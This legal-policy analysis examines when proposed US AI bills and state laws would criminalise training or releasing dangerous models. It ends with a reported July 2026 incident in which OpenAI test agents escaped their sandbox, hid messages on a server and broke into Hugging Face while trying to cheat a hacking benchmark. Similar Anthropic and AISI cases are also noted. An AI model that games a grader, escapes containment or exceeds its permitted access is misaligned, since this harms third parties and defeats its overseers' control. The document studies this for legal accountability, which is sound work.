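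Critics disagree about whether today's models would already be illegal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. Ganglani writes that no current model comes close to the definition, because the best ones still fail at tasks a competent intern can do. That argument is weak, since a system can beat people at most tasks and still fail at some. Reason's objection is strong against the press release, which says both that the bill would ban systems that subvert shutdown commands and that AI has recently escaped human control. The objection is weaker against the requirement that a system exceed people in most domains.

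Reason's objection also applies to what Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems that show these characteristics, which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which suggests monitoring rather than a ban. A developer whose model deceives a tester could face prosecution under a ban, but only extra supervision under monitoring. Ganglani points out that self-improvement is a matter of degree, and that software that automatically searches for better training settings is already a weak form of it.

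Sanders has also proposed a law that avoids these problems of definition. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. An inspector can see whether a data centre is being built, but the ban would also stop data centres that nobody would use to train a dangerous model.

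### Conduct before superintelligence exists

If a ban depends on what a system can do, nobody can complete the crime until such a system exists. That is late for this bill, because its sponsors believe a system able to disempower humanity might be beyond anyone's control by the time a prosecutor could charge its makers. The threat of prison may deter people beforehand, but the state needs a rule that applies before the system exists if it is to stop a project.

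The bill has two such rules. The summary sets penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause. The bill has to say this explicitly because American federal law has no general crime of attempt. Courts usually require the prosecutor to prove that the defendant intended the crime and took a substantial step towards it, so a company's stated ambitions would matter. If its founders tell investors that they are building superintelligence and then start a very large run, they may be guilty of an attempt on day 0, even if the model turns out to be mediocre. A rival that wants only a better office assistant would not be guilty of an attempt, even if it recklessly ignores signs that it is building something more.

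The summary includes no fault element for the completed crime. Courts do not usually read that kind of omission as strict liability when the penalty is severe. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle that had been altered to fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. The owner said it had never fired automatically while he had it. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun. The Court gave weight to the possible ten-year sentence, which is half the maximum under the Sanders–Casar bill. A court would probably also require proof that an AI manager knew what the model could do, unless Congress clearly said otherwise.

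The pause is much easier to enforce because it depends on the size of the training run, so nobody has to predict or measure what the model can do. If the example run uses 2 × 10^26 operations at a constant rate over its hundred days, it passes the limit of 10^25 on day 5, and before then the developer's budget would show an intention to pass it. The word "circumvent" might also cover a company that trained several models just below the limit and then merged them.

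But the pause would also cover harmless models, and perhaps useful safety work. If "development" includes all further training, the pause would forbid developers from training a released model to refuse dangerous requests. The sponsors presumably do not want this, since they expect the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which will often require more training.

### Three developers

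If the pause were in force, every developer in the example run would have broken it by day 5. To test the ban itself, we assume that the pause has ended and that the company has its charter and an approved plan.

The hacking result on day 60 would not make the model superintelligent, because hacking is only one kind of task. A developer who reads the result and carries on has therefore probably not violated the ban. Someone could build a model capable of great damage without committing the bill's main crime. The agency might still intervene, because the sponsors' summary says it would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks.

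Suppose instead that the tests on day 60 show that the model beats people at most cognitive tasks, and the developer stops the run that afternoon. Under strict liability, its managers would still face prison, because the company had made a superintelligent system before they found out. If the crime requires knowledge, they are not guilty. The company still has the weights, though, and a ban on developing and deploying does not clearly forbid keeping them. The agency could supervise the destruction of the weights, but until it stepped in, the company could store a superintelligent model without committing a crime. An offence of possessing such a model would close this gap.

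The developer who reads the same result and continues training is the easiest to convict. From the next update onwards, its managers are knowingly developing a forbidden system, and the prosecutor needs only the test report, the training log and proof that the managers read the report. If the statute instead made the crime complete only at the end of the main run, on day 100, a prosecutor who wanted to act sooner would have to charge an attempt.

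A third developer runs no broad tests until day 110, during post-training. Its model may have had the same abilities on day 60, but if the crime requires knowledge, its managers commit no crime during those fifty days. They become guilty if they continue post-training after reading the results. If they stop training and use the model inside the company, their guilt depends on whether "deploy" includes internal use. Stix and colleagues found that many legal texts leave this unclear. The ban therefore treats this developer better than the one that tested on time and carried on, even though it trained the same model for just as long. A recklessness standard would narrow the difference, but only if the prosecutor could show that the managers saw a serious risk before day 110, for instance because their previous model had almost met the definition.

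## Liability on release: the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

If a law makes only the release of a dangerous model a crime, its reach depends largely on how it defines "deploy". In December 2024, five US senators led by Mitt Romney introduced a bill of this kind, S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Anyone who knowingly released a model that a federal official had prohibited would have faced up to ten years in prison. The bill's other penalties were civil. The bill lapsed when the congressional term ended two weeks later. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct.

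### What counts as release

A criminal law should define release as only the developer's own act of giving outsiders access. Drafters have worded this definition in several ways, and the differences matter most when a company gives access to only a few outsiders.

Under S. 5616, to deploy a model was to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it "outside the custody of the developer", which expressly included publishing it as open source. Giving one outside user free access was enough. But when people use a chatbot, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so a defence lawyer could argue that the model never left the developer's custody. The better reading is that the users are outside that custody, since otherwise "provide access" would add little to "release" and "sell". However, American judges resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a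 drafter should mention services by name and say whether a model leaves the developer's custody when the developer runs it in another company's data centre.

SB 1047's ban on risky models covered making a model available for commercial or public use, as well as most internal use. The EU's AI Act uses "placing on the market", meaning a model's first supply in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Because only the first supply counts, a court has a single date to use, but it is unclear whether relaunching the same weights with weaker safeguards would be a new placing on the market.

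Two bills from July 2026 add further variations. Senator Mark Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) has a section on testing models "prior to public release". According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before introducing the model into interstate or foreign commerce. A private sale to a bank in another state would count as interstate commerce but not as public release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, covers making a model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

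The table shows how four of these wordings would probably apply.

| Wording | A few selected partners | Outside safety testers | The company's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside the developer's custody (S. 5616) | Release | Release | Not release |
| Commercial or public use (SB 1047) | Release if the use is commercial | Not release | Not release, but a separate part of the ban covered most of it |
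| Placing on the market (EU AI Act) | Release if the supply is commercial | Usually not release | Release in some cases |
| Available to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation (FRONTIER Act) | Release | Not release | Not release |

Anthropic's limited launch of Mythos Preview would be a release under the FRONTIER Act's wording, because the partners used the model to find flaws in software, not mainly to evaluate it. An outside laboratory that checked the model for dangerous abilities would fall within the Act's exception for evaluation. S. 5616 had no such exception, so on a literal reading, a developer that invited outside testers before completing the official evaluation would already have deployed its model. The exception needs a limit, however, because otherwise a company could sign up large numbers of customers and call them all evaluators.

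### How S. 5616 would have worked

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, headed by an Under Secretary. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, from Senator King's office, compares the planned evaluations to CFIUS, the government committee that checks foreign takeovers of American companies for national security risks.

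The crime concerned release, but developers also had duties during training. They had to follow government standards for securing the weights and for reducing the five risks, starting with the choice of data and including red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A developer that broke these rules owed a civil fine of up to $1 million a day, even if nobody was harmed. In the example run, if the government's standard required the same security as the company's own protocol, the fine could have reached $180 million by the day of release. That is about eighteen times SB 1047's maximum for a first violation involving the smallest covered model.

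Before releasing a model, the developer had to run an evaluation designed by the new office and submit the results with a written notice. The evaluation measured how far the model raised the five risks above a baseline of what a person could do without access to a covered model. On this wording, a company could hardly defend a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival had already released an equally dangerous one.

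The Under Secretary could then open a review but did not have to. Any review had to finish within 90 days. If it found that the developer had done too little to reduce the risks to national security, the Under Secretary could prohibit the release but had to explain why. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and each could take another 90 days.

To convict someone of the bill's only crime, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the Under Secretary had prohibited a model and that the defendant then knowingly released it. "Knowingly" would probably have applied to the prohibition as well as the release. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court read the same word in a gun law to require proof that the defendant knew he belonged to a group barred from having guns. A manager who had received the Under Secretary's decision could not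 plausibly claim ignorance of the prohibition, but an engineer who carried out the launch might.

The order of these steps left a large gap. The Under Secretary could open a review only after receiving a notice, and could prohibit a model only after a review. A company that released a dangerous model without giving notice would therefore have committed no crime under the bill, though its managers could have been imprisoned if it had given notice and then released the model despite a prohibition. It would still have owed the civil fine for failing to give notice. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order it to comply, and courts can punish people who defy their orders.

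The bill also did not clearly require a developer to wait for the result of a review, although the Secretary of Commerce could have issued regulations on timing. If the company in the example run sends its notice on day 130 and the review takes the full 90 days, any prohibition comes on day 220, forty days after the public release. If the model is an online service, a prosecutor could still treat each new customer after that date as a fresh act of providing access. But if the company published the weights on day 180, it finished the act before the prohibition, and its managers are not guilty. Both gaps would close if it were a crime to release a model without giving notice or before the review is over.

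Even without those gaps, a civil fine might not deter a large company. The maximum of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which is comparable to the cost of developing a leading model. A company that expects to earn more than that could treat the fine as a business expense. The threat of prison is different because the managers who make the decision cannot pass the sentence on to the company.

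### Models that only the company can use

S. 5616 defined a covered model partly as one "accessible to users in the United States". It defined a developer to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of a covered model. These definitions conflict, because no outside user has access to a model at the start of training.

Read literally, the condition about users would have defeated most of the bill. Nobody would owe any duty during training, because the model would not yet be covered. There would be nothing to review before release either, because a model awaiting its first release is not accessible to the public. A court would probably avoid this result by asking whether the developer *planned* to give Americans access. In the example run, the security and red-teaming duties would then apply from day 0, because the company intends a public release.

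But the same reading leaves out a company that plans to keep its model to itself. It could train a model with strong hacking abilities, ignore the security standards and use the model to speed up its own research without breaking any rule in the bill. If it later decided to sell the model, the duties would begin with that decision, long after the security had been needed. A court could narrow this gap by treating the company's American employees as users, so that the model would be covered once they started working with it. Internal use would still not count as deployment, because the model would remain in the developer's custody.

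The condition could also let an American company whose model the Under Secretary had prohibited offer it only to customers abroad, then argue that it was no longer a covered model because nobody in the United States could use it. The sponsors are unlikely to have wanted this, since they were worried about hostile states and terrorists. The law could prevent it by covering any model that an American company trains above the threshold, wherever its users are.

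### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, leaves out the condition about users. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations and defines "deploy" almost word for word as S. 5616 does. Its definition of a developer also includes anyone who starts a training run, and adds anyone who *owns* such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A firm that buys a finished model and publishes the weights could therefore count as deploying it under S. 2938. Under S. 5616, the firm could argue that it was not a developer because it had neither created nor trained the model.

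Despite these similarities, S. 2938 differs in what it would forbid, which is releasing a system without complying with a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy requested for it, which could include code, training data and weights. But the bill sets no safety standard for models to meet. If the tests showed that a model could help someone attack a power grid, the department would write a report, and a company that had cooperated could release the model the next day. The programme is meant to collect evidence for later legislation, and the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days.

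The penalty is a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum and no prison term. The bill does not state whether the fine is civil or criminal. It is probably civil, since the bill has no fault element and provides no other punishment, but the bill should specify this.

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, supports the bill but criticises it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The criticism is correct, because no developer would have to report automatically at either point. However, the duty to hand over materials on request does not depend on release. If the example run uses 2 × 10^26 operations at a constant rate, the model passes the threshold on day 50. From then on, the Secretary could request a checkpoint and test it,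 but might not know that there was anything to request.

Hawley and Blumenthal were still seeking a vote a year later. In September 2026, they told congressional leaders that recent hacking by rogue AI agents had removed any lingering doubt about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Speaker of the House signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections.

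### What release offers a prosecutor

A public launch is much easier to date than the start of internal use, because the company announces it, customers sign up, and outsiders record when the weights appeared online.

Release also gives investigators a particular model to test, the version that customers received, so they do not have to predict what a planned training run will produce or argue about which checkpoint was first dangerous. They need to secure a copy quickly, because a developer can change an online service overnight. The copy should include the filters and other safeguards around the weights, because under S. 5616 the question was whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs. A company could otherwise get approval for a well-protected product and later sell the same weights with looser controls. The bill did not specify whether loosening the controls would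 require a new notice.

A similar dispute could arise if a company retrained a prohibited model for a week, renamed it and claimed that it was no longer the one the Under Secretary had prohibited. A prosecutor could compare the two sets of weights, but the bill had no rule for how different they had to be to count as separate models.

By the time of release, the company has usually written down much of what it knows. Under S. 5616, a prosecutor would have had the company's evaluation results, its notice and the Under Secretary's explanation. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, would also require developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new or substantially changed model. The report would give the release date, the developer's risk assessments and the steps it took to reduce the risks. These rules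 largely match recent state laws, according to the forum. Illinois, like California and New York, now has such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

This evidence would help most with an offence of *recklessly releasing a dangerous model*. In the example run, the prosecutor could show that the company saw the hacking result on day 60, learned on day 140 that its agents had reached an outside server, and still launched the model on day 180. A jury could infer that managers who had read both reports saw the risk. The defence could answer that the company had fixed the problem before launch, and the main issue would then be the quality of the safeguards on day 180. In both cases the jury would be judging a decision the managers made after receiving test results. The managers could also have avoided the crime by not releasing the model, which makes a severe sentence easier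 to justify.

### What a release offence misses

Nothing in the first 179 days of the example run is a release, so a manager who ignores the hacking result on day 60 is not guilty. Using the model inside the company on day 130 is not a crime either, even if the model could damage the company's own systems or help build a more dangerous successor.

The incident on day 140 harms an outsider, but it is not a release, because the agents reached the other company's server without the developer deciding to give anyone access to the model. In October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Liability would then follow from the hacking, whether or not the company had released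 the agents.

A coalition of advocacy groups has also asked Congress to look beyond release. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), it argued that recent incidents showed the need to examine models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Senate negotiators were discussing a narrower power at the time. Their draft would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

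Even when the law applies, waiting until release is a problem for open-weight models. If a company publishes a prohibited model, the crime is complete at about the moment when strangers can start copying it, and a conviction will not get the copies back. S. 5616 did not make it a crime to attempt a forbidden release, so prosecutors who learned of the plan a day earlier could not have charged the company on that basis. They could have asked a court to stop the upload, and they might have charged the managers with conspiracy, because federal law punishes people who agree to commit a crime once one of them takes a step towards it.

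Liability on release also handles theft poorly. Suppose the missing security lets a thief copy the day 60 checkpoint and post it online. The public now has the model, but the company has not deployed it, because deployment under both S. 5616 and S. 2938 is an action the developer takes to provide access. S. 5616 does provide civil fines for poor security. But if its condition about users is read literally, the model would become a covered one only when the thief made it accessible to Americans, which is too late for a duty to prevent theft. S. 2938 places no security duty on developers.

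The thief would probably escape S. 5616 too. A thief who fine-tuned the model would count as its developer, and posting the result would be deployment, but the Under Secretary would have received no notice and so could not have prohibited it. Ordinary laws against computer intrusion and trade-secret theft would apply to the thief but not to the careless company. A drafter could reach the company by extending "release" to access that a developer *recklessly allows* others to obtain. In the example run, the managers would have little defence if they knew that the security was missing and had read the hacking result. But the prosecutor could charge them only after someone had taken the weights.

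## Whether a state could punish training under federal preemption bills

Preemption is the power of Congress to override state law. Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject, and courts can also infer preemption when a state law conflicts with a federal one. Some members of Congress want to bar state laws on the development of AI models while leaving states free to regulate their use. Such a rule could stop a state from punishing unsafe training but might still let it punish unsafe release.

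A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year ban on state laws that restrict or regulate AI models and systems, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The version that the House had passed exempted provisions with criminal penalties, so a state could have kept a rule in force by making violations a crime. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) interprets the Senate vote as a clear rejection of the ban but sees lasting pressure to centralise authority. The two main proposals of 2026 are much narrower than the 2025 ban, but neither exempts crimes aimed at developers.

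### What the federal texts would forbid

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 and invited comments before any formal introduction (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Its definition of development, quoted in Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), covers a developer's acts on a model "prior to its deployment", including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

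The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the exceptions: laws of general applicability, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. Because the definition depends on a date, internal use before release probably counts as development. If so, the ban would cover everything the company does to the model until day 180 in the example run.

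Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Bullock calls the preemption sweeping and points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no firm precedent. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, argues that the clause covers only models, which the draft defines as sets of trained weights, and that most state AI laws would survive because they regulate products built on models, such as chatbots and hiring tools. The reply is more persuasive about those products, but a crime of unsafe training regulates model development under either reading.

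ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) objects to the split itself, because all the core safety work happens during development. A state that can act only after deployment cannot require a company to do that work.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026) described in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. The U.S. House of Representatives text drops the distinction between development and deployment. It would instead bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports to government. This ban has no expiry date. The bill does not define "new", so a state might argue that its existing duties are not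 new, although the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would override.

The FRONTIER Act exempts from preemption generally applicable laws "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". It separately lets states regulate how deployers and users deploy or use AI, including through criminal law, but only if the state puts no substantive obligations on developers "with respect to model development, training, evaluation, or release". This second exception therefore groups release with development, whereas the June draft treats it as deployment, which states may regulate.

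Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had used almost the same words a year earlier. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposed a three-year ban on new state obligations concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. The ban would apply only where those obligations regulate a developer's training, evaluation or release of a model. Ball prefers negligence law to rules on how companies build models, and the draft keeps general criminal law in place.

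None of these texts is law, and Ball's is only a private proposal. The FRONTIER Act is H.R. 9925 and had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

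### When the state laws apply

The main duty in the California, New York and Illinois laws is to publish a safety framework, and it applies to the company rather than to any particular training run.

California's SB 53 requires a company with annual revenue above $500 million to follow its published framework, which must cover security for unreleased weights. This duty already applies when a training run starts, though the start itself triggers no new duty. If the protocol in the example run is the company's SB 53 framework, the missing security is a violation on day 0.

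The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had a release trigger, which prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul had agreed amendments with the legislature before signing, and the amended Act drops the prohibition and largely follows SB 53. It takes effect at the start of 2027.

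Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026. It is the only one of the three that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

| Law | At or before training | Before or at release | During internal use | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No separate duty, but large developers must already follow their framework | Publish a report on the model | Manage catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries | $1 million per violation |
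| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Framework, plus a filing on ownership | Publish a report on the model | Framework must cover it | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, plus a filing on ownership | Publish a report on the model | Framework must cover it; outside audits | $3 million for a repeat violation |

The Illinois penalties appear to be civil, like those in California and New York, since the Illinois law closely follows New York's. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

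DLA Piper and the Future of Privacy Forum both think the June draft could displace all three laws. But some duties might survive, such as a report due when a company releases a model, because it arguably concerns an activity "upon" deployment, which the draft leaves to the states.

The FRONTIER Act would probably remove the duties to report, undergo audits and publish a framework. It is less clear whether it would remove the rule that a company must *follow* its framework, because following a security plan is neither disclosure nor an audit. California might still be able to require companies to follow the frameworks they have, even if it could no longer require them to write one.

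The FRONTIER Act would also create a federal duty tied to training. A large developer would have to keep a current statement of its ownership and contacts on file to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model. The civil penalty would be $10,000 a day, which is trivial compared with the cost of a training run.

### Three state offences

Suppose a state legislature creates two new crimes, and a prosecutor there also brings a charge under an existing one. The table gives the likely result if each federal text became law as written.

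| State offence | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without required security | Barred for three years | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Releasing a model despite known danger | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Reckless endangerment under ordinary law | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Whether the offence attaches at training or at release would therefore matter most under the June draft. Under the other two texts, what a state requires of developers would matter more than when the offence attaches.

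### Training without security

A state might make it a crime to start or continue a large training run without specified protection for the weights. This is the easiest case under the June draft, because the offence applies only to AI developers and the act it prohibits is training.

The three-year limit would only partly help the state, because the US Constitution forbids states to punish conduct that was not a crime when it happened. If a state could not have the offence in force during those three years, it could never prosecute anyone for training runs that took place then.

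The state might try to avoid the ban by criminalising the *release* of any model that a company had trained without the required security. A similar tactic failed in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the sales ban, because otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of what they produced. The June draft expressly protects laws on deployment, which gives the state a better argument than California had, but a court could still treat the offence as a rule about training.

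Under the FRONTIER Act, the same offence falls outside all three forbidden subjects. The legislature could not require an outside inspection or official approval before training, because the bill's definition of auditing includes both.

A limit on an exception does not extend the ban itself. This answers the argument a defence lawyer would make, that the exception for laws on use does not protect state obligations on developers over training. Ball's draft should lead to the same result, since securing model weights has nothing to do with pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health.

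The company could still argue that the state offence conflicts with the federal scheme. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a state rule can be preempted in this way even if the statute's express ban does not cover it. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including how developers protect their weights. If the department deliberately gave companies a choice of security methods, a state law that imprisoned managers for choosing one of them would risk preemption. A state offence of ignoring the company's own security plan would be less likely to conflict. The bill's emergency powers to halt a model would not bar a state offence, because the clause that makes those powers exclusive binds only federal officials.

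Location is also a problem for an offence that attaches at training. A state can usually prosecute only if some of the conduct or its effects occur there. New York could charge a company that offers a dangerous model to New Yorkers, but it would struggle to charge a California company for a training run in Texas.

### Releasing a model despite known danger

A state could instead make it a crime to release a model while knowing that it could seriously help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. The June draft would probably allow this law, because the prohibited act takes place on day 180, when deployment begins. The prosecutor would use tests from months earlier, but only to prove what the managers knew.

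The draft treats deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy as part of development. A crime of approving an unsafe release, or of failing to test beforehand, would therefore cover conduct that the state may not regulate. A charge of attempted release would raise the same problem, since no deployment has occurred.

The FRONTIER Act leads to a similar result for a different reason. A ban on knowingly dangerous releases is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports, so the state does not need the Act's exception for laws on deployment. That exception would not apply anyway, because the crime puts an obligation on developers with respect to release. If the legislature also required an independent evaluation before release, the Act would preempt that requirement.

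### Reckless endangerment

A prosecutor could avoid most of these problems by charging a crime that isn't specific to AI. New York, for example, punishes any reckless conduct that creates a substantial risk of serious physical injury to another person. But California, where many of the leading developers are based, has no general offence of this kind.

Both federal texts exempt general laws from preemption, and neither limits that exemption to conduct after release. The FRONTIER Act mentions criminal law only in its exception for deployers and users, but its separate exception for general laws is broad enough to include criminal law. One sentence in Ball's draft exempts general laws only if they put no obligations on developers over training or release, while a later sentence exempts them without that condition. A court would probably follow the later sentence, since a duty not to endanger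 people applies to everyone.

The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to let federal regulation override ordinary state criminal laws. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), it allowed Kansas to prosecute unauthorised immigrants who had used other people's Social Security numbers to get jobs, even though federal law closely regulates their employment.

The prosecutor's main difficulty would be proving the offence. The untrained weights on day 0 put no one at risk of injury. The poorly protected checkpoint might do so by day 60, but the prosecutor would have to show that the risk of serious injury was substantial and that the accused manager was aware of it. A risk only to computers or bank accounts would not be enough.

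## Harm during testing, before any release: the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The incident closely resembles day 140 of the example run. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a crime of releasing a dangerous model would not have covered the incident. Ordinary hacking law also fits the case poorly, because no person meant the agents to break in.

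### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) describes only the research model as "unreleased". To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its products normally have. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through an internal server that was connected to the internet. They took over this server, left messages for one another on it and used it to reach the internet.

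The agents were looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they continued the attack, which did not improve their scores.

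The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run get onto the internet without permission. Around this time, a team at OpenAI notices such access. |
| 26 June | Agents in a hacking test gain administrator control of the internal server. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test. They decide that they need not stop it. |
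| 5–6 July | After the server fails, staff discover the takeover, shut the server down and fix the flaws they know about. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network and traces it to the intrusion. |
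| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used publicly exposed credentials to access accounts on four other services.

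The lasting damage seems to have been modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agents issued every destructive command to its cloud services with a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI encrypted the research model, cut off access to it and delayed some of its training runs.

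Other tests had gone wrong in similar ways. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during hacking tests. It blamed a configuration error that had left the test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's briefing, that Anthropic found these cases only when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check its records, and that two of the three companies had noticed nothing. Britain's AI Security Institute then found 19 unsanctioned actions, some aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of its own 122 test runs, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

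### How the proposed triggers would have applied

The research model would probably not have been a covered model under S. 5616, the lapsed Romney bill, because OpenAI never meant to give outsiders access to it. In that case, the bill would not have required OpenAI to contain it. GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because, if OpenAI had already released it, a prosecutor could in theory have charged the company over that release. But the harm came from a version with fewer safeguards that only OpenAI could use.

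The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence would not have covered a model just because it was good at hacking, but the bill's temporary pause would probably have stopped the training.

A crime of *starting* to train without a required safeguard would have been hard to prove, because OpenAI had a sandbox and the agents escaped through flaws that even the maker of the server software had not known about. An expert might still have objected to giving agents a server with an internet connection, but an inspector who only checked whether a sandbox existed would have passed the setup.

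If the crime were *continuing* without adequate safeguards, a prosecutor would have a much stronger case on two dates. On 27 June, staff learned that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, and let the test continue. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over the server. The defence could reply that staff had fixed every flaw they knew of, and that the agents then found a new one. There had already been two escapes through the same server, so the jury would have to decide whether the managers saw the risk of a third and had no good reason to take it.

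Proving what any one manager saw would be difficult. According to OpenAI, one team noticed the forbidden internet access in May, the staff on call investigated the alert in June, and the leaders who handled the July failure did not understand the significance of the message board. In 1987, a federal appeals court let a jury convict a bank by adding together what its different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to follow that ruling, and prosecutors cannot use the method to convict an individual manager.

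The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require the ability to shut a model down, backed by civil penalties, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. That ability would have helped in this incident only if someone had decided to use it. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes. Under that law, a developer must report losing control of a model only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury.

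### Hacking without a hacker

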